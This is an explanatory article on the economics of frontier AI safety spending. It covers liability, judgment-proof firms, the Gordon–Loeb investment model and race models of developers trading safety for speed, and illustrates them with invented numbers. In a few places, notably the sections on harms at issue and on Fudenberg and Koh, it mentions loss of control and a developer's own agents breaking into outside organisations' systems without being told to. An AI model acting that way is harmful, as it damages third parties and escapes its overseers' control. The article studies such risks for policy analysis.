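# The economics of information security applied to underinvestment in frontier AI safety

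## Why software stays insecure, and why the explanation is applied to AI developers

The economics of information security, or security economics, studies how incentives affect the safety of computer systems. It began as an attempt to explain why companies kept selling software with weaknesses that attackers exploited and engineers often knew how to avoid. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that incentives were at least as much to blame as the inadequate technical tools that people usually blamed. The people who could prevent a failure, he observed, were often not the people who suffered from it. The first workshop on the subject met at Berkeley in 2002. In *Economics and Information Security* (2006), the security writer Bruce Schneier told a general audience that the fundamental problems of computer security now lay in applying technology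 rather than in the technology itself.

Economists and lawyers have since applied this reasoning to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They suspect that these companies spend less on safety than society would want. If so, the remedies that governments and markets have tried on software (liability, disclosure, audits, insurance, purchasing rules, pressure through intermediaries) might also work on AI developers. But software is still so insecure that this is far from certain.

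### Card fraud in the United States and Britain

Anderson's opening example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks suffered much less fraud.

Anderson's earlier paper, *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), gives the details. The American rule came about after a court believed a customer over the bank's experts. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed transactions unless they could prove fraud by the customer. Some customers abused this, which cost the average bank an estimated $15,000 a year. British banks denied that their systems were ever at fault, and told people who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or confused, or that a relative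 had robbed them. In one case, a clerk issued himself an extra card on a Hastings woman's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. The bank didn't believe her, and the theft came to light only because the clerk confessed.

British banks had spent more on security than American ones, despite bearing less of the loss from fraud. Anderson recalled in *Security Economics* (2012) that this puzzled him for years, until the economist Hal Varian explained it in 2000 as moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. Staff who knew that nobody would take complaints seriously became careless, and the banks spent the money on measures that did little to stop the fraud.

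This evidence is only suggestive. Anderson did the research while advising plaintiffs who were suing British banks, and he relied on interviews with former bank employees and criminals, victims' statements and published reports. American and British banks must have differed in more than the rule on liability. He also thought card forgery was worst in Italy, which he attributed to fake cash machines and to real ones that worked offline, without mentioning who bore the loss. Still, the cases show how the carelessness came about. They also give a reason to be wary of judging AI companies by their safety budgets, since ranking American and British banks by security spending would have put them in the wrong order.

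### Four reasons why software stays insecure

*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) reviewed the young field in *Science*. Four mechanisms from that literature matter most for AI.

A negative externality is harm that falls on people other than the one whose choice caused it. Anderson and Moore compare insecure computers to air pollution. In early 2000, attackers took over large numbers of poorly protected machines and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. According to Anderson, Varian observed that a computer owner might happily pay $100 for software that protects his own machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop that machine from attacking Amazon or Microsoft.

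Buyers also can't see how secure a product is. In the early 1990s, banks bought sealed devices to guard the secret keys behind their customers' PINs. Anderson found that very few banks had the expertise to tell a good device from a mediocre one. A device might derive some of its keys from the time of day, which left about a million possible keys instead of the roughly 72 quadrillion the buyer expected, but it looked like any other device from the outside. Buyers won't pay for a difference they can't detect, so the careful manufacturer gets nothing for the extra work. Economists call this a market for lemons, after an analysis of used cars. In software, the seller often doesn't know the quality either.

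Pressure to reach the market first also keeps software insecure. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, and switching to another takes time and money, so an early leader may keep the market for years. A company that sells an operating system must also win over outside programmers, and strict security makes their work harder. Microsoft shipped Windows 95 and 98 with little or no security support. Anderson describes the attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and considers it perfectly rational in many such markets.

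The last mechanism is the weakest-link structure, in which everyone's protection depends on the least careful participant. Anderson and Moore compare it to a medieval city under siege, where each family guards one stretch of the wall and the city's defence depends on the laziest family. Writing a program can be like this, since one careless programmer can introduce the hole that lets an attacker in. If each of a hundred programmers has a one per cent chance of leaving a serious hole, the chance that the finished program has at least one is about 63 per cent, and it grows with every new hire. Testing instead depends on total effort, so each additional tester helps. Anderson and Moore therefore advise software companies to hire more testers, and fewer but better programmers.

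These problems need different solutions. A fully accurate security label would help a product's buyers but not Amazon, which was attacked using badly protected machines that other people had bought.

### Frontier developers and the harms at issue

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the standard examples of frontier developers, but it is less clear which other companies belong in the group. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies had a frontier safety framework, a document that describes the tests and precautions a developer intends to adopt as its models become more capable. This count is only a rough guide to the number of frontier developers, because having a framework does not show how capable a company's models are.

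Three kinds of harm are at issue. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to do damage, such as breaking into computers or helping to make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't readily stop it. The third is an attack by a developer's own agents (models that can use software tools), in which they break into an outside organisation's systems during training or testing without being told to. The external cost is clearest in the third case, because the victim may never have bought anything from the developer and has no price or contract through which to demand more care.

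### What counts as too little

Underinvestment means spending less on safety than the amount that would minimise the total cost of precautions and harm across society. Suppose a safety test costs a developer $10 million and prevents $30 million of expected harm, of which $5 million would have fallen on the developer. Running the test would leave society $20 million better off in expectation but the developer $5 million worse off. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models firms that deploy AI and uses the same benchmark, in the form of a hypothetical planner who counts the breach losses to outsiders that the firm ignores.

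By this standard a firm can also spend too much. The $10 million test would be a waste if it prevented only $4 million of harm in total, even if it brought good publicity. Anderson and Moore describe software vendors that neglect security while they build a market, then add too much of it later to make it hard for customers to leave. Money can also go to the wrong place. Anderson complained in 2012 that only a small fraction of cyber-security spending did much good. The British government had added £650 million for 2011 to 2015, of which £20 million went to the police, who could arrest the few gangs behind many online scams.

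Whether a study finds underinvestment in safety can depend on the benchmark it uses. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. These businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. They may still invest less than society would want, because the industry's profits don't account for the people it harms. The supplier, which represents the frontier developer, may invest too little even to maximise industry profits, because the businesses that benefit from its safety work don't fully pay it for that benefit.

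### The market-failure diagnosis and its evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) contains the most widely backed statement of the case against leaving safety to the market. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, although the advisory panel endorses no particular policy.

Its reasoning is close to Anderson's. Private firms have less reason to pay for prevention when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Many of the harms fall on third parties. Its example is non-consensual intimate imagery, whose victims suffer harm that the product's price doesn't reflect. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, and governments that see AI as a strategic asset face a similar choice. It's unclear how well existing liability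 law can correct this, because a harm may be hard to trace to a design choice, and model developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility. Outsiders also know much less than developers do about training data, internal test results and unreleased models.

The chapter says cautiously that market dynamics "may" create a mismatch between what companies do and what society needs, and that companies "may" lack sufficient incentive to reduce harm. Bengio and colleagues are firmer about how little evidence there is. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence on whether these work in the long run, and without better incident reporting it's hard to say how consistently companies apply them. The chapter doesn't estimate how far safety spending falls short. Its argument from incentives is a good reason to look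 for underinvestment, but it doesn't establish that underinvestment exists.

Two other papers add to the argument without closing this gap. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that firms keep the gains from speed and leave others with risks that nobody has checked. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to a positive externality: safety research has high upfront costs, and its results also benefit rivals. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, appeared in a 2017 paper and remains central to frontier systems across the industry. A company that can't keep such benefits to itself will probably do too little exploratory research, though the article calls this something to "strongly suspect" and doesn't claim to have measured it.

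### Where AI may differ from software

Economists of information security try to explain why people don't apply remedies that already exist. For AI, only some of the remedies exist. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers can't yet reliably train models to behave as intended, or give robust numerical assurances that a model will avoid a particular harm. Any underinvestment in AI safety would then include research that nobody has done, and making developers liable for harm can't immediately produce a fix.

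The possible losses may also have no precedent. Card fraud happened often, and its cost to banks and customers could be added up. A catastrophe from misuse or loss of control might happen once and cause losses greater than the responsible company could pay. Much of the formal work doesn't cover such catastrophes. Tsoy, for example, limits his model to lower-impact errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

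Data on losses are scarce, which makes it hard to set an insurance premium, a fine or a safety standard. Error rates were hard to establish even for British cash machines, which handled some three million transactions a day in 1992. That year a government minister said that errors affected at most two transactions a day. Under pressure from litigation, the figure rose in steps to 1 in 34,000, about 44 times the original rate, and Anderson's own guess was 1 in 10,000. There is no comparable volume of trials from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe.

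The best AI systems also improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation takes years, so a rule may address a model that nobody uses any more. This is part of what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

Finally, training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it. A small number of models support applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a single fault can spread to all of them. Software markets also tend towards dominant firms, so the difference is one of degree. Having few producers may even help, because a regulator or an insurer can watch a dozen companies far more easily than the millions of computer owners in Varian's example.

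### The kinds of evidence

Formal models can show what a profit-seeking developer would do under stated assumptions, but not whether those assumptions fit any real company. In controlled experiments, researchers observe what people choose in a simplified race or audit, usually for small stakes. The developers' own conduct (their spending, promises and delayed releases) is more direct evidence, but it is harder to interpret because outsiders see only part of it and can't observe what the same company would have done under other rules. Computer security offers natural experiments, such as data breach disclosure laws, which American states adopted at different times. It also has decades of court cases, insurance policies and government contracts that show how the remedies worked on software, though the same remedies may not work on AI. Technical measurements can establish how often different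 models fail in the same way, or how much traffic an internet provider can block, but they don't reveal a company's motives.

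## Models of one developer's spending on safety

The simplest formal models leave out competitors and calculate how much one firm should spend to make a bad event less likely, given what the event would cost that firm. The best known is from computer security. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) calculates how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. The same method can also be used to compare what a frontier developer would choose to spend on safety with what would be best for everyone.

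### The Gordon–Loeb model

Suppose a firm spends z on protection, an attack then succeeds with probability p(z), and a successful attack causes a loss L. Gordon and Loeb also include the chance that anyone attacks in L. The firm chooses z to minimize p(z)L + z, its expected loss plus its spending. It therefore keeps spending as long as another dollar cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar.

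The model needs three assumptions about p(z). Information that is perfectly safe stays safe whatever the firm spends. If the firm spends nothing, the chance of a breach stays at its starting value, v. Each extra dollar lowers the chance, but by less than the dollar before it. Enough spending can bring the chance as close to zero as the firm likes, but never to zero. The model also assumes that the firm decides only once how much to spend against a single threat, and that it can make attacks fail but can't discourage attackers. Finally, the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $1 million.

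A firm like this never spends as much as vL, the loss it would expect with no extra protection. Gordon and Loeb found a much tighter limit for two families of functions. The first is p(z) = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys, and the second is p(z) = v^(αz + 1). In both, the best amount to spend is always below 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the expected loss, and often well below it. For the first family, the highest possible share is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which is 25 per cent when β is 1, about 30 per cent when β is 2, and closer to 1/e as β grows.

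In the second family, very vulnerable information may not be worth protecting. With L at $400,000 and α at 0.00001, spending pays only if the starting chance of a breach is between roughly 10 and 70 per cent. Above that range, a modest sum barely reduces the chance of a breach. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company's plan to sell one of its divisions, which can leak through so many people that even mild secrecy costs too much. A developer that thought a safety problem was nearly hopeless would have a similar reason to spend little on it, so low spending isn't proof of carelessness.

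The 37 per cent limit does not hold for every p(z) that meets Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, a question they had left open. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Willemson considered a case where a finite sum b buys complete protection: p(z) = v(1 − z/b)^k for any z below b. The best amount to spend can then approach 50 per cent of the expected loss. He showed that the end of this curve can be adjusted to satisfy all the original assumptions without changing the result. When he dropped a smoothness condition on the curve, the share could come arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. In that extreme case, each dollar removes almost as much risk as the one before, so a firm that has reason to spend at all should keep spending until the risk is almost gone.

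*Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later exposition of the model, reports that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the 37 per cent rule to a large range of functions, but that it can fail where Lelarge's assumptions don't hold. The rule also assumes no fixed costs. Gordon and Loeb point out that a fixed cost is added to the optimal spending and can push the total above the limit. Exploratory AI safety research has high upfront costs, so it would be a mistake to treat 37 per cent as a budget rule for frontier developers.

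### Counting the harm to outsiders

So far L has included only the firm's own loss. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, added the harm a breach does to others. They found that counting this harm raises the right level of spending by at most 37 per cent of the expected external harm.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer's model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and spending z million dollars on safety lowers that chance to p(z) = 0.02/(0.01z + 1). The first $100 million halves the risk, and halving it again takes another $200 million. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of L million dollars, the best amount to spend, in millions, is 100 × (√(0.0002L) − 1), or nothing if that is negative.

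| Loss that the decision-maker counts | Best spending on safety | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $0 | 2% |
| $20 billion | $100 million | 1% |
| $50 billion | $216 million | 0.63% |
| $300 billion | $675 million | 0.26% |
| $1 trillion | $1,314 million | 0.14% |
| $5 trillion | $3,062 million | 0.06% |

Suppose the catastrophe would cost society $1 trillion, of which the developer would bear $50 billion. The developer spends about $216 million on safety, which leaves a 0.63 per cent chance of catastrophe. The best amount for society would be about $1,314 million, which would reduce the chance to 0.14 per cent. The extra $1.1 billion would prevent about $4.9 billion of expected harm, but the developer doesn't spend it because 95 per cent of the benefit would go to other people.

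The error runs in the same direction for any p(z), not just the invented curve, as long as the firm counts a smaller loss than the planner. If the planner's choice left more risk than the firm's, it would have to be cheaper, or the planner would never pick it. But if the saving justified the extra risk for the planner, who has more to lose, it would more than justify it for the firm, which would have made the same choice. So the firm never leaves less risk than the planner, and usually leaves more. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) makes the same point about cyber-security, that externalities may lead companies to underinvest rationally. The argument assumes that the firm gains nothing from safety except a lower chance of its own loss. A developer that won customers by looking careful might spend more.

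The size of the shortfall depends heavily on the curve. If each dollar bought a tenth as much protection (0.001 instead of 0.01), the developer would spend nothing when it should spend about $3.5 billion. If each dollar bought ten times as much, it would spend $90 million when it should spend $437 million. The shortfall therefore ranges from about $350 million to $3.5 billion, depending on a number that nobody has measured for a frontier model. The starting risk of 2 per cent is just as uncertain. The 2015 limit doesn't help much either, because it caps the shortfall in the original example at about $7 billion, when the true figure is $1.1 billion.

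Another reason not to take the dollar figures seriously is that Gordon and Loeb say their model isn't intended for catastrophic losses or for protecting national assets, because risk-neutrality is unrealistic when so much is at stake. People will usually pay extra to avoid a small chance of ruin. The example ignores this, so for a given curve it probably understates how much spending society should want.

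### When the loss is more than the firm can pay

Making a developer pay for all the harm it causes can correct its underinvestment in safety only if it has the money. A firm that can't pay for all the damage it could cause is judgment-proof, a problem the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986. A company worth $10 million loses the same $10 million whether it does $10 million of damage or $10 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent the damage beyond $10 million.

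Suppose the catastrophe in the example would cost $5 trillion and the law holds the developer liable for all of it, but the developer has only $1 trillion to lose. The developer still spends $1,314 million, when it should spend $3,062 million. Stricter liability can't close this gap, because the developer already stands to lose everything it has.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout notes that a firm that would go bankrupt after an accident is partly spending its victims' money on safety, since they would otherwise have received it as compensation. This makes safety cheaper for the firm, which in theory could even take too much care. The discount is trivial for rare disasters, at about a seventh of a cent on the dollar when the chance of bankruptcy is 0.14 per cent. Trout also cites research on environmental damage that found strong evidence that firms with too little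 to lose take less care.

He then asks whether AI companies are in this position. He works for a company that insures AI risks, although it didn't fund the article, and he mainly wants to know whether compulsory insurance would make developers safer. He had previously argued that judgment-proofness was the industry's main distortion, but here he concludes, to his surprise, that other problems matter at least as much.

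Trout's test is whether a company could survive a liability of about $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and a market value of a trillion or more. Many startups probably could not. Their main assets are algorithms, brands and staff, which are hard to sell to pay a debt, and California's ban on non-compete clauses lets employees leave for competitors. Trout thought that Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors, and that OpenAI might too, unless its backers panicked and tried to sell. He considered xAI more likely to survive, because it had an expensive supercomputer and the backing of the world's richest man. These judgements rest on finances from mid-2025, and Trout stressed how volatile the startups were.

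So his finding is reassuring about the biggest companies, but only for a loss of $20 billion. He chose that figure because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, not as an estimate of the damage an AI system could do. It is sensible for deciding whether insurance would help, but it is only a fiftieth of the $1 trillion loss in the example and a 250th of the $5 trillion one.

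That reassurance does not hold for losses on that scale. On the invented curve, a company with $300 billion to lose would spend $675 million, less than a quarter of what a $5 trillion loss would justify. The company's market value might be several times its net assets, but much of that value reflects expected future profits, which such a disaster could also destroy. A startup with less than $5 billion at stake would spend nothing extra. Human extinction is the extreme case, because no one would survive to seek damages from the company.

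Trout has another argument that doesn't depend on the size of the loss. He asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. His gut feeling, which isn't evidence, is that they wouldn't. But the question exposes a weakness of the basic model, in which the firm cares only about its current assets. Real owners also care about future profits, and some AI executives believe that they are deciding the fate of humanity. Such beliefs could make them more careful or more determined to build advanced AI first.

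### A developer that sells to other businesses

Frontier developers also sell access to their models to other companies, which have their own reasons to want them safe. Tsoy models a provider whose clients compete with each other, such as travel agencies that use the same AI model to answer customers. The chatbot lowers the agencies' costs, but it might also give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking and damage the agency's reputation. In the basic version of Tsoy's model, only the agencies bear the losses from such accidents, so the provider's incentive to make the AI safer comes from the fees it can charge.

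Events happen in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. Each client bargains with the provider over its fee for using the model.
3. Each client decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The clients compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

At each step, everyone knows what has already happened and tries to maximise profit. Tsoy therefore solves the model backwards, starting with the competition for customers and then working out the earlier decisions.

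More safety data reduces accidents, with diminishing returns. The curve relating the two has the same mathematical form as the first of Gordon and Loeb's two families. The provider's data helps every client but fits each client's work less well than the client's own data. Each client and the provider split the gain from their deal according to their bargaining power, treating the other clients' deals as settled.

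Clients have a selfish reason to invest heavily, because a client with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. It ignores the profits that those rivals lose. A hypothetical example, constructed for this report, applies Tsoy's formulas to five clients with moderately similar products (m = 5, γ = 0.5 and β = 1 in his notation). Each client values a cut in its costs at 2.3 times what the cut is worth to the whole industry, and aims for about 50 per cent more safety data than would maximise joint profits.

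If the benefit to consumers is counted along with profits, though, the same five clients invest about 3 per cent too little. Eight or more clients would invest too much even by this measure. Neither measure includes the harm that accidents do to consumers. When Tsoy adds it in an appendix, the result is ambiguous, because safer models cause fewer accidents per use but also lower costs, so people use them more.

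The provider, by contrast, collects too little safety data, because its clients bargain for part of the gain from its safety work. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power, clients pay a flat subscription, and the provider's data loses value for clients' tasks according to a square root. The provider then collects a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry, as long as clients are still adding their own. The clients would be willing to pay jointly for more, but they don't, because each negotiates alone after the provider has decided how much to collect.

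In Tsoy's model, clients top up the provider's safety work to a target level, so if the provider does less, they do more, and the final product is as safe as before. The provider's underinvestment makes safety more expensive, because several clients each pay for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. Underinvestment makes the product less safe only where the provider's best contribution would have exceeded the clients' target. Moving some of the clients' existing liability to the provider wouldn't change the result, because the provider would charge higher fees.

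All of this depends on clients being able to see how safe the AI model is before they agree on a price. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, drops that assumption. In it, firms spend on security to protect both themselves and their clients, but the clients can't observe how much the firms spend. The firms may try to signal that they are careful, but they still underinvest. This is probably more realistic for a frontier developer, since outsiders see little of its internal testing.

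Tsoy's reasoning would be hard to extend to the catastrophic risks his model excludes. He considers errors such as toxic replies and bad advice, which become rarer in a fairly predictable way as training data grows. These errors also cost the client money, so the client will pay for a safer model or make the model safer itself. If a developer's own agents break into another organisation's systems during testing, there may be no client to do either.

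## Models of several developers: races and weakest links

A developer without competitors underspends on safety because other people would bear most of the harm. Competition gives developers another reason to underspend, even if they would lose everything in a catastrophe, because spending money and time on safety may let a competitor build the technology first. Researchers use race models to calculate how much safety developers will give up to win. An older body of theory, often illustrated with city walls, deals with protection that depends on several parties.

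### The first race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill, c, between 0 and µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster, however careful the losing teams were.

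Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, even its own. If one team cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing to a rival. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its chance of causing a disaster rises by ε. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). If that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. A disaster is more likely with more teams (a high n), more enmity (a high e) and a smaller role for skill (a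 low µ).

When every team knows every other team's skill, the leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the runner-up to undercut it. Its level of safety equals its lead in skill divided by e, so if the top two teams are equally skilled, the winner takes no precautions.

With µ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
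|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', a result that surprised the researchers. A leader that discovers a rival close behind cuts its precautions, and a team that knows it is weak skimps on safety for a chance of winning. Adding teams usually raises the risk. It can lower the risk if teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that skimped on safety.

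The paper's remedies are merging teams and building trust between them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to include sharing the winner's gains. Sharing has a similar effect to lowering e, because it makes losing the race less bad.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of being first, while safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes an existential catastrophe but delays it. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, and the resulting AGI is more dangerous.

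A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway.

An example with invented figures shows how this can be rational. Suppose success is worth $100 billion to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm $600 billion, and the winner's AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing one. Winning is then worth minus $40 billion on average (80 per cent of $100 billion, less 20 per cent of $600 billion), so every firm would be better off if nobody raced. But a firm that drops out while the others carry on still faces the same risk of catastrophe and can't win the prize, so it expects to lose $120 billion and does better by staying in.

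UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, uses this to explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation while investing billions in it. A rule that binds everyone would relieve the pressure on each of them. The explanation is plausible, but an established company that wanted rules to keep out newcomers would also have reason to behave this way.

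*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result from the mathematics of investment timing, and uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which firms rush towards an expected loss. It also answers the objection that nobody can sue after human extinction. The same flaw in an AI system might cause either a survivable disaster or extinction, and the leading developer can't tell in advance how likely each is. If it fears having to pay for a survivable disaster, it will hold back a system that might have caused extinction. This works only if the developer can pay and doesn't expect to lose even more by coming second.

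Limits on computing power, a popular proposal for slowing AI, can backfire in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number, but can make it safer when the number is below, because firms can then increase both safety and speed. With few firms, a cap would therefore delay AGI but could make it more dangerous. A government considering a cap would need to know which side of the critical number the industry was on. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious public project could also help by giving private firms a reason to be more careful.

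### When two developers would slow down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe each other and can change how fast they advance their capabilities at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety, which might represent the state of research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the level of safety. Above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β, where α is larger than β.

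Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and disaster strikes at a constant rate (the hazard) whenever capability is ahead of safety. Two firms that race advance 0.5 faster than two that keep pace with safety, which adds 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 to their profit growth rate. If the hazard is below 0.5, the extra growth is worth the risk and lasting restraint is impossible.

A firm gives up more growth when it slows down alone, because its rival's capability keeps rising. If it keeps pace with safety while the rival races, it gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1 in growth. It would therefore slow down for a while only if the hazard were above 1, in which case permanent racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

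Between 0.5 and 1, the same two firms might race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other. Both prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this range, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then races again, earns 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced throughout. But restraint can last if each firm expects its rival to respond to cheating by racing immediately. In this range, a public agreement might work without fines or subsidies by changing what the firms expect.

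Greater patience, faster progress in safety and a higher hazard all favour restraint. But the firms in the model care about a disaster only because it would end their own profits, so they race if they think one is unlikely, no matter how much it would harm everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms took some of that harm into account.

Their last result concerns secrecy. It assumes that rivals see a model only when its developer deploys it, some months after building it. A firm can then race unnoticed until it deploys the first model it built while racing. If the safe pace is half of top speed, a six-month lag gives that firm a lead worth three months of full-speed research, which it keeps even if its rival then starts racing. In the example, restraint is still impossible if the hazard is below 0.5, and possible with any lag if the hazard is above 1. Between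 those values, it is possible only if the lag is short enough. Outside evaluators who work inside a developer, such as staff from the testing organisation METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on models before their release.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that hidden models do no harm until they are deployed. This fits badly with recent experience, because a developer's own agents can attack outsiders during training or testing.

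Information about rivals is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model but helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so news about a rival only affects how many precautions they skip. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival that speeds up, but only if they see it. Real developers revise their plans all the time, so the later model is more realistic on this point. But disclosure could still have both effects, deterring developers from speeding up in secret while frightening a leader that learns how small its lead is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) concerns the pressure on those who trail.

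### How much of the race is about the prize

Developers may race because each wants the prize for being first, or because each ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these two causes and quantifies each.

He follows three developers through a takeoff period, which starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. It uses a fixed 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

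More capable models are more dangerous, and improving them quickly adds to the danger. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. A slower developer therefore reaches each stage better prepared, but it also spends longer with models that are already dangerous. Most of the danger comes at the end. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses the same takeoff figures, the hazard at full speed rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month, a rate at which a catastrophe within one month would be about 70 per cent likely.

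The developers share a hazard, because a catastrophe at any one of them destroys all three businesses. A developer that speeds up counts the risk to its own business but not to the other two. Speeding up also improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, since a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. If all three speed up equally, their odds of winning stay the same but the risk of catastrophe rises.

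Gan compares this race with a common rule that sets one research share for all three, chosen to maximise their combined payoff. He also removes each force separately:

| What drives the developers | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize, and ignoring rivals' losses | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
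| Ignoring rivals' losses only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the prize first closes 63 points of that gap, or 91 per cent. If developers first start to count each other's losses, the risk falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and removing the prize afterwards closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same improvement in its odds of winning. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the gap.

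Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers the chance to about 4 per cent. The prize accounts for 69 per cent of the gap if it is counted first and 20 per cent if it is counted second, an average of 44 per cent. So whether the prize is the main cause of the gap depends on how dangerous AI is, which Gan doesn't claim to know.

Gan takes the 18 months, which isn't a finding either, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 75 per cent, the three companies and a judgement that strict government caps on risk would lower the 75 per cent to 40 come from the same example. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that half the danger at full speed comes from having dangerous models rather than from improving them, and that the prize is half of the industry's value. He then sets the value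 of a head start so that racing developers spend 50 per cent of their computing power on research. The prize was almost bound to look important, because this method attributes to it any speed that the other forces can't explain.

Small changes to these inputs matter. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's value and a head start counted for as much as before, racing would carry a 49 per cent risk instead of 75 per cent. If full-speed risk were below about 12 per cent, no value of a head start would produce the assumed race. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 per cent, but argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

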